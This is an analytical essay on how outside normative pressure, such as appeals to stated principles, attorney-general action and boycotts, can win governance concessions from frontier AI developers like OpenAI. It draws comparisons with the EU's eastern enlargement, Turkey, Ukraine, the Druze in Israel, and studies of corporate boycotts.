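# How outside normative pressure can produce governance concessions from powerful AI developers

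## The parties, the pressure and the kinds of concession

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its nonprofit parent's control over the business. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with "civic leaders" and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states.

Outside normative pressure is an attempt by people with little formal power over an organisation to change its behaviour by holding it to principles it has publicly accepted. Campaigners used it on governments and manufacturers long before anyone tried it on AI companies. It matters for AI because a handful of firms, the frontier developers, build the most capable general AI models, and hardly anyone outside them has a formal say in how they do it. This pressure has produced both enforceable rules and non-binding statements.

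The *challenger* is the weaker party that objects. In OpenAI's case the challengers included former employees, labour and nonprofit groups and Elon Musk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The *target* is the powerful company or state the objection is aimed at. The *audience* is everyone whose good opinion the target needs, such as customers, staff, investors, voters or allies. An *enforcer* is a body that can compel the target, such as a court, an attorney general or an arbitrator. One person can have two of these roles. An employee who signs a protest letter is a challenger and also part of the audience, because the company needs to keep employees like her.

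A *shared norm* is a principle that challenger and target have both publicly accepted. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Because OpenAI already accepted that principle, its critics only had to argue that the plan broke it. This kind of argument doesn't work without a shared norm. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* summarises a debate in which the political scientist Thomas Risse makes this point about the European Union. He argues that appeals to shared values depend on whether the opponents of new members themselves see the EU as a club of liberal democracies.

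### Pressure, bargaining, persuasion and compulsion

Normative pressure gives a company a reason to hold back even though it would still rather go ahead. If it goes ahead, its audience will see it break its word and think less of it. A persuaded company, by contrast, has come to believe that the challenger is right and would keep to the new course with nobody watching.

Bargaining works by offering or withholding money, votes and other things the target wants for their own sake. In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more ordinary for-profit form (The Conversation, *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, 2026). Those investors did not need to appeal to a principle. Legal compulsion alone does not require one either, because a court order applies even to a company with no reputation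 to lose.

Real cases combine all of these. An attorney general who cites a charity's own mission is appealing to a shared norm but could also sue, and a customer who leaves in disgust also stops paying. It is therefore more useful to ask what the norm added, and whether the same legal or financial pressure would have produced the change without it, than to ask whether a case was "really" about norms or power.

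### A ladder of concessions

Concessions differ in who can hold the target to them. The table below shows six ascending levels of a single promise by Northmoor, an invented developer, about testing whether new models would help someone make a biological weapon.

| Rung | Invented example | Who can enforce it | Who can cancel it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Northmoor's chief executive tells a conference that the company takes biological risk seriously | Nobody | The company, by falling silent | It might not: the words are too vague to breach |
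| Policy the company can change | Northmoor publishes a rule that it will test every model before release | Its own managers and board | The company, by editing the page | A leak, or an outsider who notices a missing test report |
| Policy with outside checking | Northmoor lets a university laboratory repeat the tests and publish the results | Nobody, though the laboratory can embarrass the company | The company, by ending access | The laboratory's report, or the lack of one |
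| Contract | Northmoor promises a hospital chain that it will supply only tested models | The hospital chain, in court or arbitration | Both parties together, or either one when the term ends | The chain asks for the test records that the contract entitles it to |
| Agreement a court can enforce | Northmoor settles a case with an attorney general, and a judge enters the testing rule as a judgment | The attorney general, by going back to the judge | The judge | Reports to the attorney general, demands for documents, complaints from staff |
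| Statute | A legislature requires the tests of every large developer | Whichever body the statute names | The legislature, or a court that strikes the law down | Compulsory filings, inspections, whistleblowers |

The rungs are ordered by how firmly a promise holds, not by how much it requires, so a voluntary policy can require far more than a statute. A famous example from the bottom rung is Google's "Don't Be Evil", which the company included in its 2004 prospectus for investors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* notes that the motto had no legal force.

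A document does not always fit just one kind of concession. Attorneys general can settle without suing through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which they often file in court. A consent judgment resolves a complaint that the attorney general has already filed. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection* (2021) describes both. Which one a company signs affects how quickly an enforcer can act if the company breaks it.

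A *symbolic concession* answers criticism without changing what the target may or must do. Most statements are symbolic. A *substantive concession* changes the target's conduct or rules, but the target can still reverse it on its own. Northmoor's testing policy is substantive for as long as Northmoor follows it, with or without the laboratory. A *binding concession* is a change that someone outside the target can enforce and the target cannot cancel alone. Contracts, court-enforceable agreements and statutes are all binding, but a contract protects only the people who signed it, so the public could not stop Northmoor and the hospital chain from agreeing to drop the testing clause.

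A policy can go from substantive to symbolic while its wording stays the same. Sociologists call this *decoupling*, meaning that an organisation adopts a policy on paper but does not change its practice. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argued that organisations take on formal structures because the world around them expects it, gain legitimacy by doing so, and then keep those structures separate from daily work. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) drew attention to another gap, between means and ends, where an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little to achieve its goal. For example, Northmoor might run every test it promised but choose tests too easy to reveal any danger. An enforcer can catch skipped tests from the records, but needs technical knowledge to recognise useless ones,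 and without it may certify that all is well.

Companies can also do the reverse and keep up a good practice while avoiding any written policy on it. Nobody can then accuse them of breaking a promise if they stop.

### Who governs a frontier developer

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also have a duty to the public because each is a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose legal purpose includes a stated public benefit. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* statute requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the benefit named in its charter.

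The duty is weaker than it sounds, because directors do not owe it to the outsiders who are supposed to benefit. They meet it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and together they must own 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2% would cost about $30 billion, so a stock-market listing would cut the cost of a right to sue by a factor of 15,000. A campaign group might be able to raise $2 million, but it would still have to win under the same lenient test.

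The statute also does little to inform the public. It requires a report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. A company's own charter or bylaws can require more frequent or public reports, but Delaware law does not mandate the yearly report to shareholders and the public that The Conversation describes.

Voting power in these companies depends on more than how much money each party has invested. At Anthropic, an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, while the seven co-founders jointly direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company's board through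 a special class of share and would keep that control even if it sold its 26% stake, according to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026).

The main documents on the dangers of the models themselves are *safety frameworks*, in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger level. Because the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it, the framework is on the second rung of the ladder, except where state law has begun to attach duties to it.

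Challengers therefore start with little information and few formal powers. They cannot see test results or board papers unless the company publishes them or an insider leaks them. Most have no vote, and a vote may not help much. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Meta pushed back for years against shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. Challengers also usually have no right to sue, either over a PBC's public duty or, in most states, over the misuse of a charity's assets.

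### What a state attorney general can do

An attorney general can fill that last gap. The attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, and in most states is the only person with both the power and the standing (the right to bring a case) to pursue charity directors who misapply funds or breach their duties. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018) describes the role. Directors owe a charity a "duty of obedience" to follow its mission and governing documents. A charity's mission statement is therefore both a shared norm and a legal standard, so a critic who says that a charity has betrayed its purpose has already made part of the case for a legal claim.

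Most states have adopted some version of a model statute that lets the attorney general stop acts outside a nonprofit's legal powers, remove directors and ask a court to dissolve the organisation. Such laws also require a nonprofit to give notice before it merges or sells major assets, so the attorney general can object before the deal closes. But the attorney general may only supervise a charity, not run it. Directors meet their legal duty, even when they turn out to be wrong, if they act with ordinary prudence and in what they reasonably believe to be the organisation's interest.

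California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting assets held by charitable trusts and "public benefit corporations". In California's nonprofit law, that term means a kind of nonprofit, unlike Delaware's for-profit PBC. According to the California Department of Justice's *Demystifying the DOJ* (2022), the office develops cases from public complaints, press reports, annual filings and notices from probate courts. A challenger who cannot sue can therefore still prompt an investigation by filing a complaint. The investigation is confidential, however, and the person who complained may wait a long time to learn whether it produced any result.

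Every state also authorises its attorney general to enforce a consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Many attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands, which require documents and sworn answers before any suit is filed, a power that Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* notes most private litigants lack. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* lists injunctions, civil penalties and repayment to consumers among the remedies. This authority does not depend on a charity being involved, so it can reach developers that never had a nonprofit parent. California used it in November 2026, when the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public.

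### Telling whether pressure was the cause

A company that changes course after criticism may have been about to change anyway. Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but it shows little about why OpenAI reversed. ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash* (2025) reports that critics sent an open letter to the two attorneys general and that OpenAI then gave up its plan. But the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) says the state's investigation had lasted a year and a half. The inquiry had therefore been running for about a year when OpenAI reversed, so the dates cannot separate the letter's effect from the inquiry's.

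The target's own explanation for a concession is easy to find but hard to trust. OpenAI credited the attorneys general while it still needed their approval. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave employees the same reason, Fortune (2025) reported, and ten days later OpenAI (2025) repeated it in a letter to California's attorney general that also accused Musk of "harassment and misinformation". A company in that position has good reason to flatter the enforcer and to deny its loudest critic any credit. An attorney general who announces that his office "secured concessions" also has an interest in the explanation, because he is describing his own success. Explanations that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight.

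Documents from before the decision are better evidence, especially board minutes, internal emails and successive drafts that show a clause changing after a particular meeting. Outsiders rarely see them except through lawsuits or leaks.

Similar companies that nobody pressed offer another comparison. Anthropic is a PBC without any comparable campaign to make it one, and OpenAI already planned to become a PBC before the reversal, so OpenAI's adoption of that form is not evidence that pressure worked. Nonprofit control is a better candidate for a concession won by pressure, because OpenAI kept it after planning to end it, even though its investors wanted a more conventional structure. However, there are only a few frontier developers, and their origins differ too much for any of them to be a close match for OpenAI. A rougher comparison can be made within a single company by looking at which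 of the challengers' demands it met, which it refused, and whether an enforcer backed the ones it met.

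## How a stated principle is turned against the party that stated it

OpenAI's critics could turn to two attorneys general, so it is hard to tell how much their appeal to principle added. The effect of such an appeal is easier to judge when no one can enforce it. In the early 1990s, the former communist states of central and eastern Europe asked to join the European Community, which became the core of the European Union (EU) in 1993. No court could order the Community to admit them, and most of its members were reluctant, but by March 1998 the EU had opened the accession process with ten of the applicant states.

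Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) describes *rhetorical entrapment*, in which a party is pushed to act on a principle because it has endorsed it in public and would lose standing by refusing. It starts when a government endorses a principle, either sincerely or because doing so demands little. Later the principle becomes harder to follow, and the government does something else. A challenger then points out the inconsistency to an audience that accepts the principle. If the government refuses to change, that audience will conclude that it never meant what it said and will trust its arguments less in future. When this loss looks worse than complying, the government complies, or at least stops objecting.

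Challengers can turn a principle against the party that stated it even if they use it only because it favours them. But that party has to care about its standing among people who hold the principle.

### The EU's eastern enlargement

Britain, Denmark and Germany were the only members of the twelve-member Community that wanted an early commitment to admit the newcomers. Schimmelfennig calls those three the "drivers" and the rest (Belgium, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) the "brakemen".

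These positions mostly followed from national interests. Germany produced 27% of the EU's output in 1996 but accounted for 41% of EU exports to the region, while France produced 18% and accounted for 7%. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland drew heavily on the common budget and stood to lose money to poorer newcomers. By one estimate, the applicants' economies were equal to 3% of the EU's, but their farmland was equal to 44%, and farm subsidies were a large part of EU spending. France also feared that the new members would side with Germany. Britain was far away and traded little with the region, but its Conservative governments seem to have hoped that enlargement would make the Community less tightly integrated.

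The applicants had little to bargain with. Most did 40% to 65% of their trade with the EU, while the whole region accounted for at most about 5% of the EU's external trade. Germany could not credibly threaten to build a rival bloc with its eastern neighbours, because it had a far larger stake in the EU.

At first, therefore, the stronger side got the arrangement it preferred, association without membership. The first association agreements, signed in December 1991, freed trade in industrial goods but made exceptions for agriculture, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the sectors in which the applicants could compete. They gave the applicants no vote and no share of the farm and regional funds. Even these terms were hard to negotiate, and Portugal blocked further concessions on textiles, France on beef and Spain on steel.

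The applicants had plenty of old statements to quote. The Community's founding treaty, in force since 1958, called on other European peoples who shared its ideal to join, and gave any European state the right to apply. Walter Hallstein, the first president of the Commission (the Community's executive), spoke in 1968 of pan-European solidarity. François Mitterrand, who later became France's president and the best-known sceptic of enlargement, said in 1980 that what people called Europe was a second-best that could not represent the whole continent. Nobody had to act on such remarks while the Soviet Union made eastward enlargement impossible. In December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall fell, the Community's leaders declared in Strasbourg that their objective was still "overcoming the divisions of Europe". The new governments in the east treated this as a promise of membership, which the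 declaration did not mention.

Hungary's government also argued from precedent, pointing out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons and left the economic problems for later. Sympathetic insiders also criticized inconsistency within the Community. Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, said in 1990 that the Community could not call Eastern European countries part of Europe and then claim to be too exclusive a club to admit them. Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, complained in 1991 about "fine speeches with a sob in your voice" on Sunday from people who opposed trade concessions on Monday.

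The member states reluctant to admit new members gave way in small steps, each hard to refuse because it required little of them at the time. France's 1991 treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland declared its support for their membership, but France still obstructed any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister, József Antall, then announced that he had confidence in the French president's word. The Commission went beyond its instructions and wrote a line about membership into the draft association agreements, and no member state formally objected. In Copenhagen in June 1993, the leaders agreed that the associated countries "shall become members" once they had stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law. In December 1995 they asked the Commission to speed up its assessments. In March 1998 the EU opened the accession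 process with all ten countries and began negotiations with five: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia.

The brakemen had not necessarily changed their minds. At summit after summit, they accepted the goal of membership with little discussion and then fought hard over minor trade concessions. The Copenhagen decision was a substantive concession but not a binding one, since any member could still have vetoed the accession treaties. Eight of the ten countries joined in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007.

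Schimmelfennig acknowledges that his evidence on motives is indirect. He worked from speeches and official documents, and he has to count silence as evidence because his theory predicts that opponents will fall silent. But a government may keep quiet for other reasons, such as expecting the talks to last for decades. The closest thing to direct testimony comes from Mitterrand's adviser Hubert Védrine, who wrote in his memoirs that Mitterrand felt he was in a morally awkward position as long as he resisted pressure from Germany and the applicants.

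### Did interests explain it anyway?

Perhaps the members were acting out of self-interest. They had reasons to want stable neighbours, and they could shift the costs of enlargement onto the newcomers when negotiating terms. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024), the introduction to a later debate on the theory, names Christina Schneider and Milada Vachudova among the scholars who dispute that self-interest alone would have led the members to offer only association.

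Schimmelfennig answers that between 1991 and 1998 neither the members' interests nor the balance of power changed enough to explain the change of policy. He also argues that supporters of enlargement did not buy off its opponents, because negotiations opened before anyone could calculate the cost of the necessary budget reforms, and the countries that paid most into the budget were resisting any increase in it. In the 2024 debate he agreed with his critics that bargaining shaped the terms of enlargement, but maintained that rhetorical action produced the general decision to enlarge.

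That rules out the possibility that the winners compensated the losers in advance. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the brakemen agreed to the principle because each expected to use its veto to recover its losses later.

### Leaving the target without a reply

Schimmelfennig's explanation depends on the target caring what its community thinks, which is hard to observe. Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, try to avoid claims about what anyone believes. They consider persuasion a poor explanation of political change, partly because researchers can rarely tell whether a politician has changed her mind or only what she says. They instead treat rhetoric as a kind of coercion.

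In their model, a claimant and an opponent argue in front of a public that will accept only certain kinds of argument. The claimant describes the situation and draws a conclusion about what should be done. The opponent can contest either, but only with arguments the public will accept. *Rhetorical coercion* occurs when the opponent has no such arguments and has to give in, whatever it privately thinks. A challenger can therefore stop trying to convince the company and start working out what it could say in reply.

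The article's case is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority who make up less than 2% of Israel's population. They seemed unlikely to win concessions because they had few votes and little money, and Israeli governments treated Arab citizens as a security problem. But Israel had conscripted Druze men since 1956, and Jewish politicians had long presented military service as the mark of a full citizen. Druze campaigners applied that idea to themselves, arguing that the state owed them the rights of citizens because they carried the duties. A minister could not deny that the Druze served, and could not call service irrelevant without contradicting what most Jewish voters believed about their own army. Governments accepted the claim in principle, and in the 1970s they began to move Druze affairs out of the special departments that dealt with Arab citizens.

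The argument left ministers with nothing to say against equality, but it gave nobody the power to make them deliver it, and the Druze remained unequal. MERIP's *Israel's Interventions Among the Druze* (1996) described the group's favoured status as largely rhetorical and pointed to the discrimination it shared with other non-Jewish citizens. *The Druze in the Army* (Halabi, 2024) drew on interviews and reached a similar conclusion, that the Druze still faced discrimination despite their service.

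The state could also change the principle. In 2018 Israel passed a law that defines the country as the national home of the Jews alone. Rami Zeedan, a Druze scholar, argues that the law threatens the social contract between the Jewish majority and the Druze (*Jewish studies researcher sees nation-state law as turning point in Israel's history*, University of Kansas, 2021). A Druze soldier can earn standing under a principle based on service but not under one based on nationality.

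### The target's ways out

A target that wants to escape can *deny the facts*. In December 1997 EU leaders left Turkey off their list of candidates, saying it did not meet the democratic criteria, which was true at the time. The drawback is that this tells the challenger what to fix. A frontier developer is in a stronger position than the EU was, because it often holds the test results that would disprove its denial.

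It can also *reinterpret the norm*, keeping the words but stretching their meaning. At its 2008 Bucharest summit, the NATO military alliance declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members but gave no date. Without a deadline, it is very hard to show that NATO has broken its promise. The study *Robust and Rhetorical Action* finds that NATO has since kept up the appearance of commitment to both countries while denying them full membership.

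France resisted eastern enlargement mainly by invoking a rival norm, the Community's commitment to ever closer union. It argued that "widening" the Community would obstruct this "deepening". The argument would have embarrassed Britain, which wanted a looser Community, but Germany and the Commission had called for both widening and deepening from the start. By 1997, when Belgium, France and Italy declared that institutional reform had to come before enlargement, they took care to add that they did not mean to block it. AI developers can also invoke a rival norm. When OpenAI withheld the technical details of its GPT-4 model in 2023, it answered complaints about openness by citing safety as well as competition.

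A target may *renounce the norm*. Viktor Orbán, as Hungary's prime minister, openly advocated "illiberal democracy", so appeals to liberal democracy had little effect on him. After threatening for weeks to veto EU membership talks with Ukraine, he left the room in December 2023 so that the other leaders could agree without him. Antoaneta Dimitrova, in the debate published by Leuffen and colleagues, reports that Orbán's move was part of a deal that involved releasing €10.2 billion in EU funds frozen over Hungary's breaches of the rule of law. Companies can renounce norms too, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

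Finally, a target can *change the audience* it answers to. Hungary held up Sweden's entry to NATO until 2024. It gave its allies no substantive reason for the initial delay, but told Hungarian voters that it was responding to Swedish criticism of their democracy. Voters could then see national pride in a delay that looked like bad faith to the allies.

Some targets attack the challenger instead of answering the argument. This tactic failed against the eastern applicants, because nobody could plausibly question the democratic record of Václav Havel, the former dissident who had become Czech president. It is easier to use against a business rival, as OpenAI did with Musk.

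### Turkey: the same norm, a different result

Turkey appealed to the same principles as the eastern applicants but is still outside the EU. It could also cite a 1963 agreement that committed the Community to examine the possibility of Turkish membership. However, it was poorer and more agricultural than any member, had more than 70 million people, most of them Muslim, and was an unstable and illiberal democracy.

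The EU made Turkey a candidate for membership in 1999, two years after refusing to do so. New leaders in Germany and Greece were friendlier to Turkey, and Turkey had threatened to veto the use of NATO facilities for EU military missions. Entrapment does not explain the reversal, because Turkey's human rights record had barely improved in those two years.

The theory explains the next decision better. In December 2002 EU leaders promised in writing to open negotiations with Turkey "without delay" if they found two years later that it met the political criteria. In these years Turkey, among other reforms, abolished the death penalty, strengthened civilian control of the army and widened the cultural rights of its Kurdish minority. In October 2004 the Commission judged that it sufficiently met the criteria. Many European politicians objected to Turkey's size, cost or religion, but none of these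 was an official ground for refusal. Negotiations opened in October 2005, although public opinion in several countries had turned against them and Angela Merkel, soon to be Germany's chancellor, wanted to offer Turkey a lesser "privileged partnership".

However, the leaders described the talks as open-ended, with no guaranteed outcome, and reserved the right to impose permanent limits on the movement of Turkish workers and on farm and regional funds. Turkish ministers had argued that such conditions violated the EU's own principles, pointing out that earlier applicants had not faced them, but they lost. It seems that the 2002 promise bound the EU to open talks, while interests decided the terms, which the promise did not cover. This explanation seems more accurate than some scholars' conclusion that bargaining explains the whole decision.

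A challenger who relies on a principle has to keep to it as well, and the EU then used the norm against Turkey. Turkey's customs agreement required it to admit ships and aircraft from Cyprus, an EU member. Turkey refused, and in December 2006 the EU suspended work on eight chapters of the negotiations. Turkey's supporters could hardly object, because they had argued that the rules must apply equally to everyone. The EU froze the negotiations in 2018 as Turkey moved further from liberal democracy.

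### Does the mechanism still work?

Ukraine applied to join the EU five days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The EU had previously refused to offer it any prospect of membership, but made it a candidate that June and agreed in December 2023 to open negotiations. Dimitrova attributes much of this change to rhetorical action. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, kept saying that his country was fighting for the EU's own values, and EU leaders began to say so too. He also made it harder for leaders to avoid a clear answer. When Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, gave a non-committal speech to Ukraine's parliament, Zelenskyy said he had asked Rutte to state publicly whether the Netherlands saw no place for Ukraine in the EU, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs.

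Dimitrova argues that the war's effect on the EU's interests does not fully explain why the EU moved toward admitting Ukraine. Her evidence is that Russian interference in the western Balkans had not led the EU to admit any country there sooner, and that the United States, Britain and Canada supported Ukraine without any offer of EU membership. The threat from Russia may still have been necessary.

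Schimmelfennig accepts much of this but thinks the norm has changed. He argues that the EU now favours countries that resist Russia and cares less about how democratic they are. Of the countries that have advanced since 2022, only Moldova scores close to Croatia, the last country to join, on a standard index of liberal democracy. Official language has changed less. Scicluna, in *Framing wartime enlargement*, finds that EU leaders speak of enlargement far more often than before the invasion but still present it overwhelmingly as a process in which applicants must earn their progress, which leaves members with a respectable reason to slow down later. Terzi and Gürkan (2026), in *Narrating Europe's future history through collective memory and emotions*, offer a third explanation, tracing the decisions to the way institutions drew on shared memory and feeling.

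Ulrich Sedelmeier tested the theory more broadly in the same 2024 debate. If entrapment works, a member should veto an applicant only on grounds that fit the community's norms, unless that member has itself drifted from those norms. Of the eleven EU and NATO vetoes since 1963 that Sedelmeier lists, three fit the prediction, four contradict it and four are unclear. Greece, a democracy in good standing, blocked North Macedonia in both organisations for about a decade in a dispute over the country's name, and Slovenia held up Croatia's application over a maritime border.

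Schimmelfennig objects that formal vetoes are rare and a poor sample, because members usually express their opposition informally before resorting to a veto. He adds that many of the cases that don't fit the theory date from before the democratic norm was established or after agreement on it broke down, around 2005. That year, French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution, and enlargement became an issue that could lose politicians votes. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the theory considerably. Entrapment now seems to happen when the norm is settled, the challenger clearly meets it, and the target answers mainly to people who believe in it.

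### What makes a principle usable

These cases suggest that a challenger should look for a principle that is *specific*, so that the target cannot reinterpret it. The promise to Turkey in 2002 named a date, a test and a consequence, and it survived three years of growing opposition. The principle should also be *written*, so that the target cannot dispute having stated it, and *recent*, or the target will say that circumstances have changed. The applicants could quote the treaty of 1958, but the Strasbourg declaration was only months old when they began to press their case. It helps if the target has *repeated* the principle, since a single statement can pass for a slip. Other people should also have *relied on* it. Turkey had rewritten its laws in reliance on the EU's promise, which made breaking it look like cheating rather than a change of mind.

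A vague principle can still be used if somebody has the authority to interpret it. "Stable democratic institutions" could mean almost anything, but the Commission applied the phrase in published assessments, and member states struggled to dispute its findings.

Outsiders can compare AI developers' conduct with three of their published commitments. OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 set out its mission to benefit all of humanity. In July 2023, OpenAI also pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Google's AI principles of June 2018 included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which Google later dropped.

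| Commitment | Specific? | Recent when challenged? | Repeated? | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mission, in the Charter | No: almost any product could be said to benefit humanity | Old, but constantly restated | Very often | Donors and staff of a charity with this purpose |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Yes, with a number and a period, though outsiders could not measure it | Yes, less than a year old | Much less often | Researchers who joined or stayed to do the work |
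| Google's weapons pledge | Fairly: it named a forbidden use, but left room to argue about a system's main purpose | No, almost seven years old when Google dropped it | For several years, as company policy | Staff who had protested against a military contract |

The computing pledge is the most precisely worded of the three. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the research team it was meant for, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had been struggling for computing power. But only OpenAI had the figures, and nobody outside the company had the authority to demand them. The mission is much vaguer, but it was the one that mattered in the 2025 settlement because two attorneys general had the power to say what it required.

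## How public criticism becomes a cost for a company

A government that breaks its word can lose standing with its allies, and in the EU's case that loss was enough to matter. A company depends on customers, employees and investors, so criticism hurts it once those people hear the accusation, believe it and start to act differently.

### From accusation to loss

In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute, an American environmental group, called a boycott of StarKist tuna because the methods used to catch it killed dolphins. Its director did not expect the boycott to greatly reduce the revenue of Heinz, which owned the brand. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) reports that he wanted the public to connect dead dolphins with a company whose own advertising presented it as caring and health-conscious.

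Few people see a picket line, so most who learn of a protest learn of it from the press. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), Brayden King, who studies organisations and social movements at Northwestern University, distinguishes two ways protests can damage a company. "Market disruption" makes it harder for the company to sell its products or raise money, while "mediated disruption" hurts its image through a third party, usually a newspaper.

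Customers often don't respond to public criticism of a company. King explains in *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, 2017) that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, because shoppers buy out of habit and the protesters may never have been customers. Animal-rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, were probably not buying much fried chicken. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Stanford University, 2021) collects some exceptions. Sales fell by 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and Woolworth's estimated that the 1960 sit-ins against racial segregation halved its profits. But the sit-ins physically occupied the lunch counters, which is different from changing shoppers' opinions.

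Investors react partly to what they expect everyone else to do. A fund manager who doesn't share the critics' concerns may still sell her shares if she expects lost customers, lawsuits or new regulation. Criticism can also deter recruits. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) mentions campaigns that mobilise students to disrupt a company's hiring, although King's boycott studies did not measure the effect on hiring.

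Public criticism can also damage a company's relations with politicians. In *Blacklisted Benefactors*, McDonnell and Werner (2015) found that after a boycott, companies gave less money to election campaigns compared with companies that had not been boycotted, and politicians refunded a larger share of what they did give. Their explanation is "associative risk", a politician's fear that a company's bad reputation will harm her own. Politicians rarely return money, so the refunds are fairly good evidence of this fear, but they do not show that the company lost any votes in the legislature. Still, an attorney general who is deciding whether to take on a company will find it easier if the company's political allies have stopped defending it.

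### What the boycott studies found

For King's 2011 study, research assistants searched five national newspapers for boycotts in the United States between 1990 and 2005. They found 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies. Some named several companies, so there were 189 targets, of which 177 had enough data for the main analysis. The causes ranged from race discrimination to the environment, and religious causes were the largest group, at 23%.

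King measured each target's *abnormal return*, the difference between how its share price moved and how it would normally have moved given the market that day. He estimated the normal movement from 239 earlier trading days and excluded cases that coincided with other company news, such as an earnings report. Over the two days starting with a boycott's announcement, targets' shares did 0.46% worse than expected on average, a loss of $46 million for a company worth $10 billion. But results varied so much between companies (the standard deviation was about 3.6 percentage points) that no manager could have been sure their own company's shares would fall, and some share prices rose.

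The share price fell further when coverage continued. Each earlier article about a boycott worsened the reaction to a new article by 0.49 to 0.70 percentage points, depending on King's controls. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) summarizes this as a fall of 0.7% for every day of coverage, which is too simple, because the first follow-up articles did little harm and the losses came as articles accumulated. Most boycotts didn't draw enough coverage for that to happen. After the announcement, the average target drew 0.59 further articles, and none drew more than six.

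When a boycott began, the share prices of companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired did better than those of unranked companies, perhaps because investors trusted the admired companies to handle it. But those companies then drew about four times as much follow-up coverage. Boycotts by large organisations got about ten times as much follow-up coverage as those by informal groups. Demonstrations and celebrity supporters also increased coverage, although none of these three factors had a clear effect on the initial share price.

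Disney had a high ranking and a well-organised opponent when the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted it in 1997 over its poor record of hiring Latino executives. Local politicians joined in, and the campaigners asked what the company's family-friendly image meant for Latino families. Sales stayed healthy, but the shares fell 3.48% below their expected level as coverage continued. Disney eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to senior positions, and the coalition called off the boycott. A small organisation of murder victims' parents had less success when it boycotted the fashion company Benetton in 2000 over advertisements featuring death-row inmates. It could not keep the press interested, and the brand was almost unharmed.

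About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's summary. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, had already found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and that this attention had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently fallen. Such companies seem to have less goodwill to help them withstand more bad publicity.

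These studies count a concession when a company publicly acknowledges the complaint and promises to meet the demand within six months of the boycott's start. They do not check whether the company kept its promise. In 2001, for example, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist, and announced a plan to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. Anyone could see that the advertisement was gone, but checking the spending would require access to Toyota's accounts. The one-quarter success rate therefore measures how often boycotts won promises, some of which may have been only symbolic.

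The success rate also covers only boycotts that at least one national newspaper reported. Nobody knows how many others there were, and companies probably ignored most of them, so the rate for all boycotts must be lower. King thinks leaving them out makes his estimates of the effect of coverage too low, if anything. A harder problem is that reporters may prefer boycotts that already look likely to succeed. Counting only articles that appeared before any concession helps, but journalists could still have guessed which boycotts would succeed.

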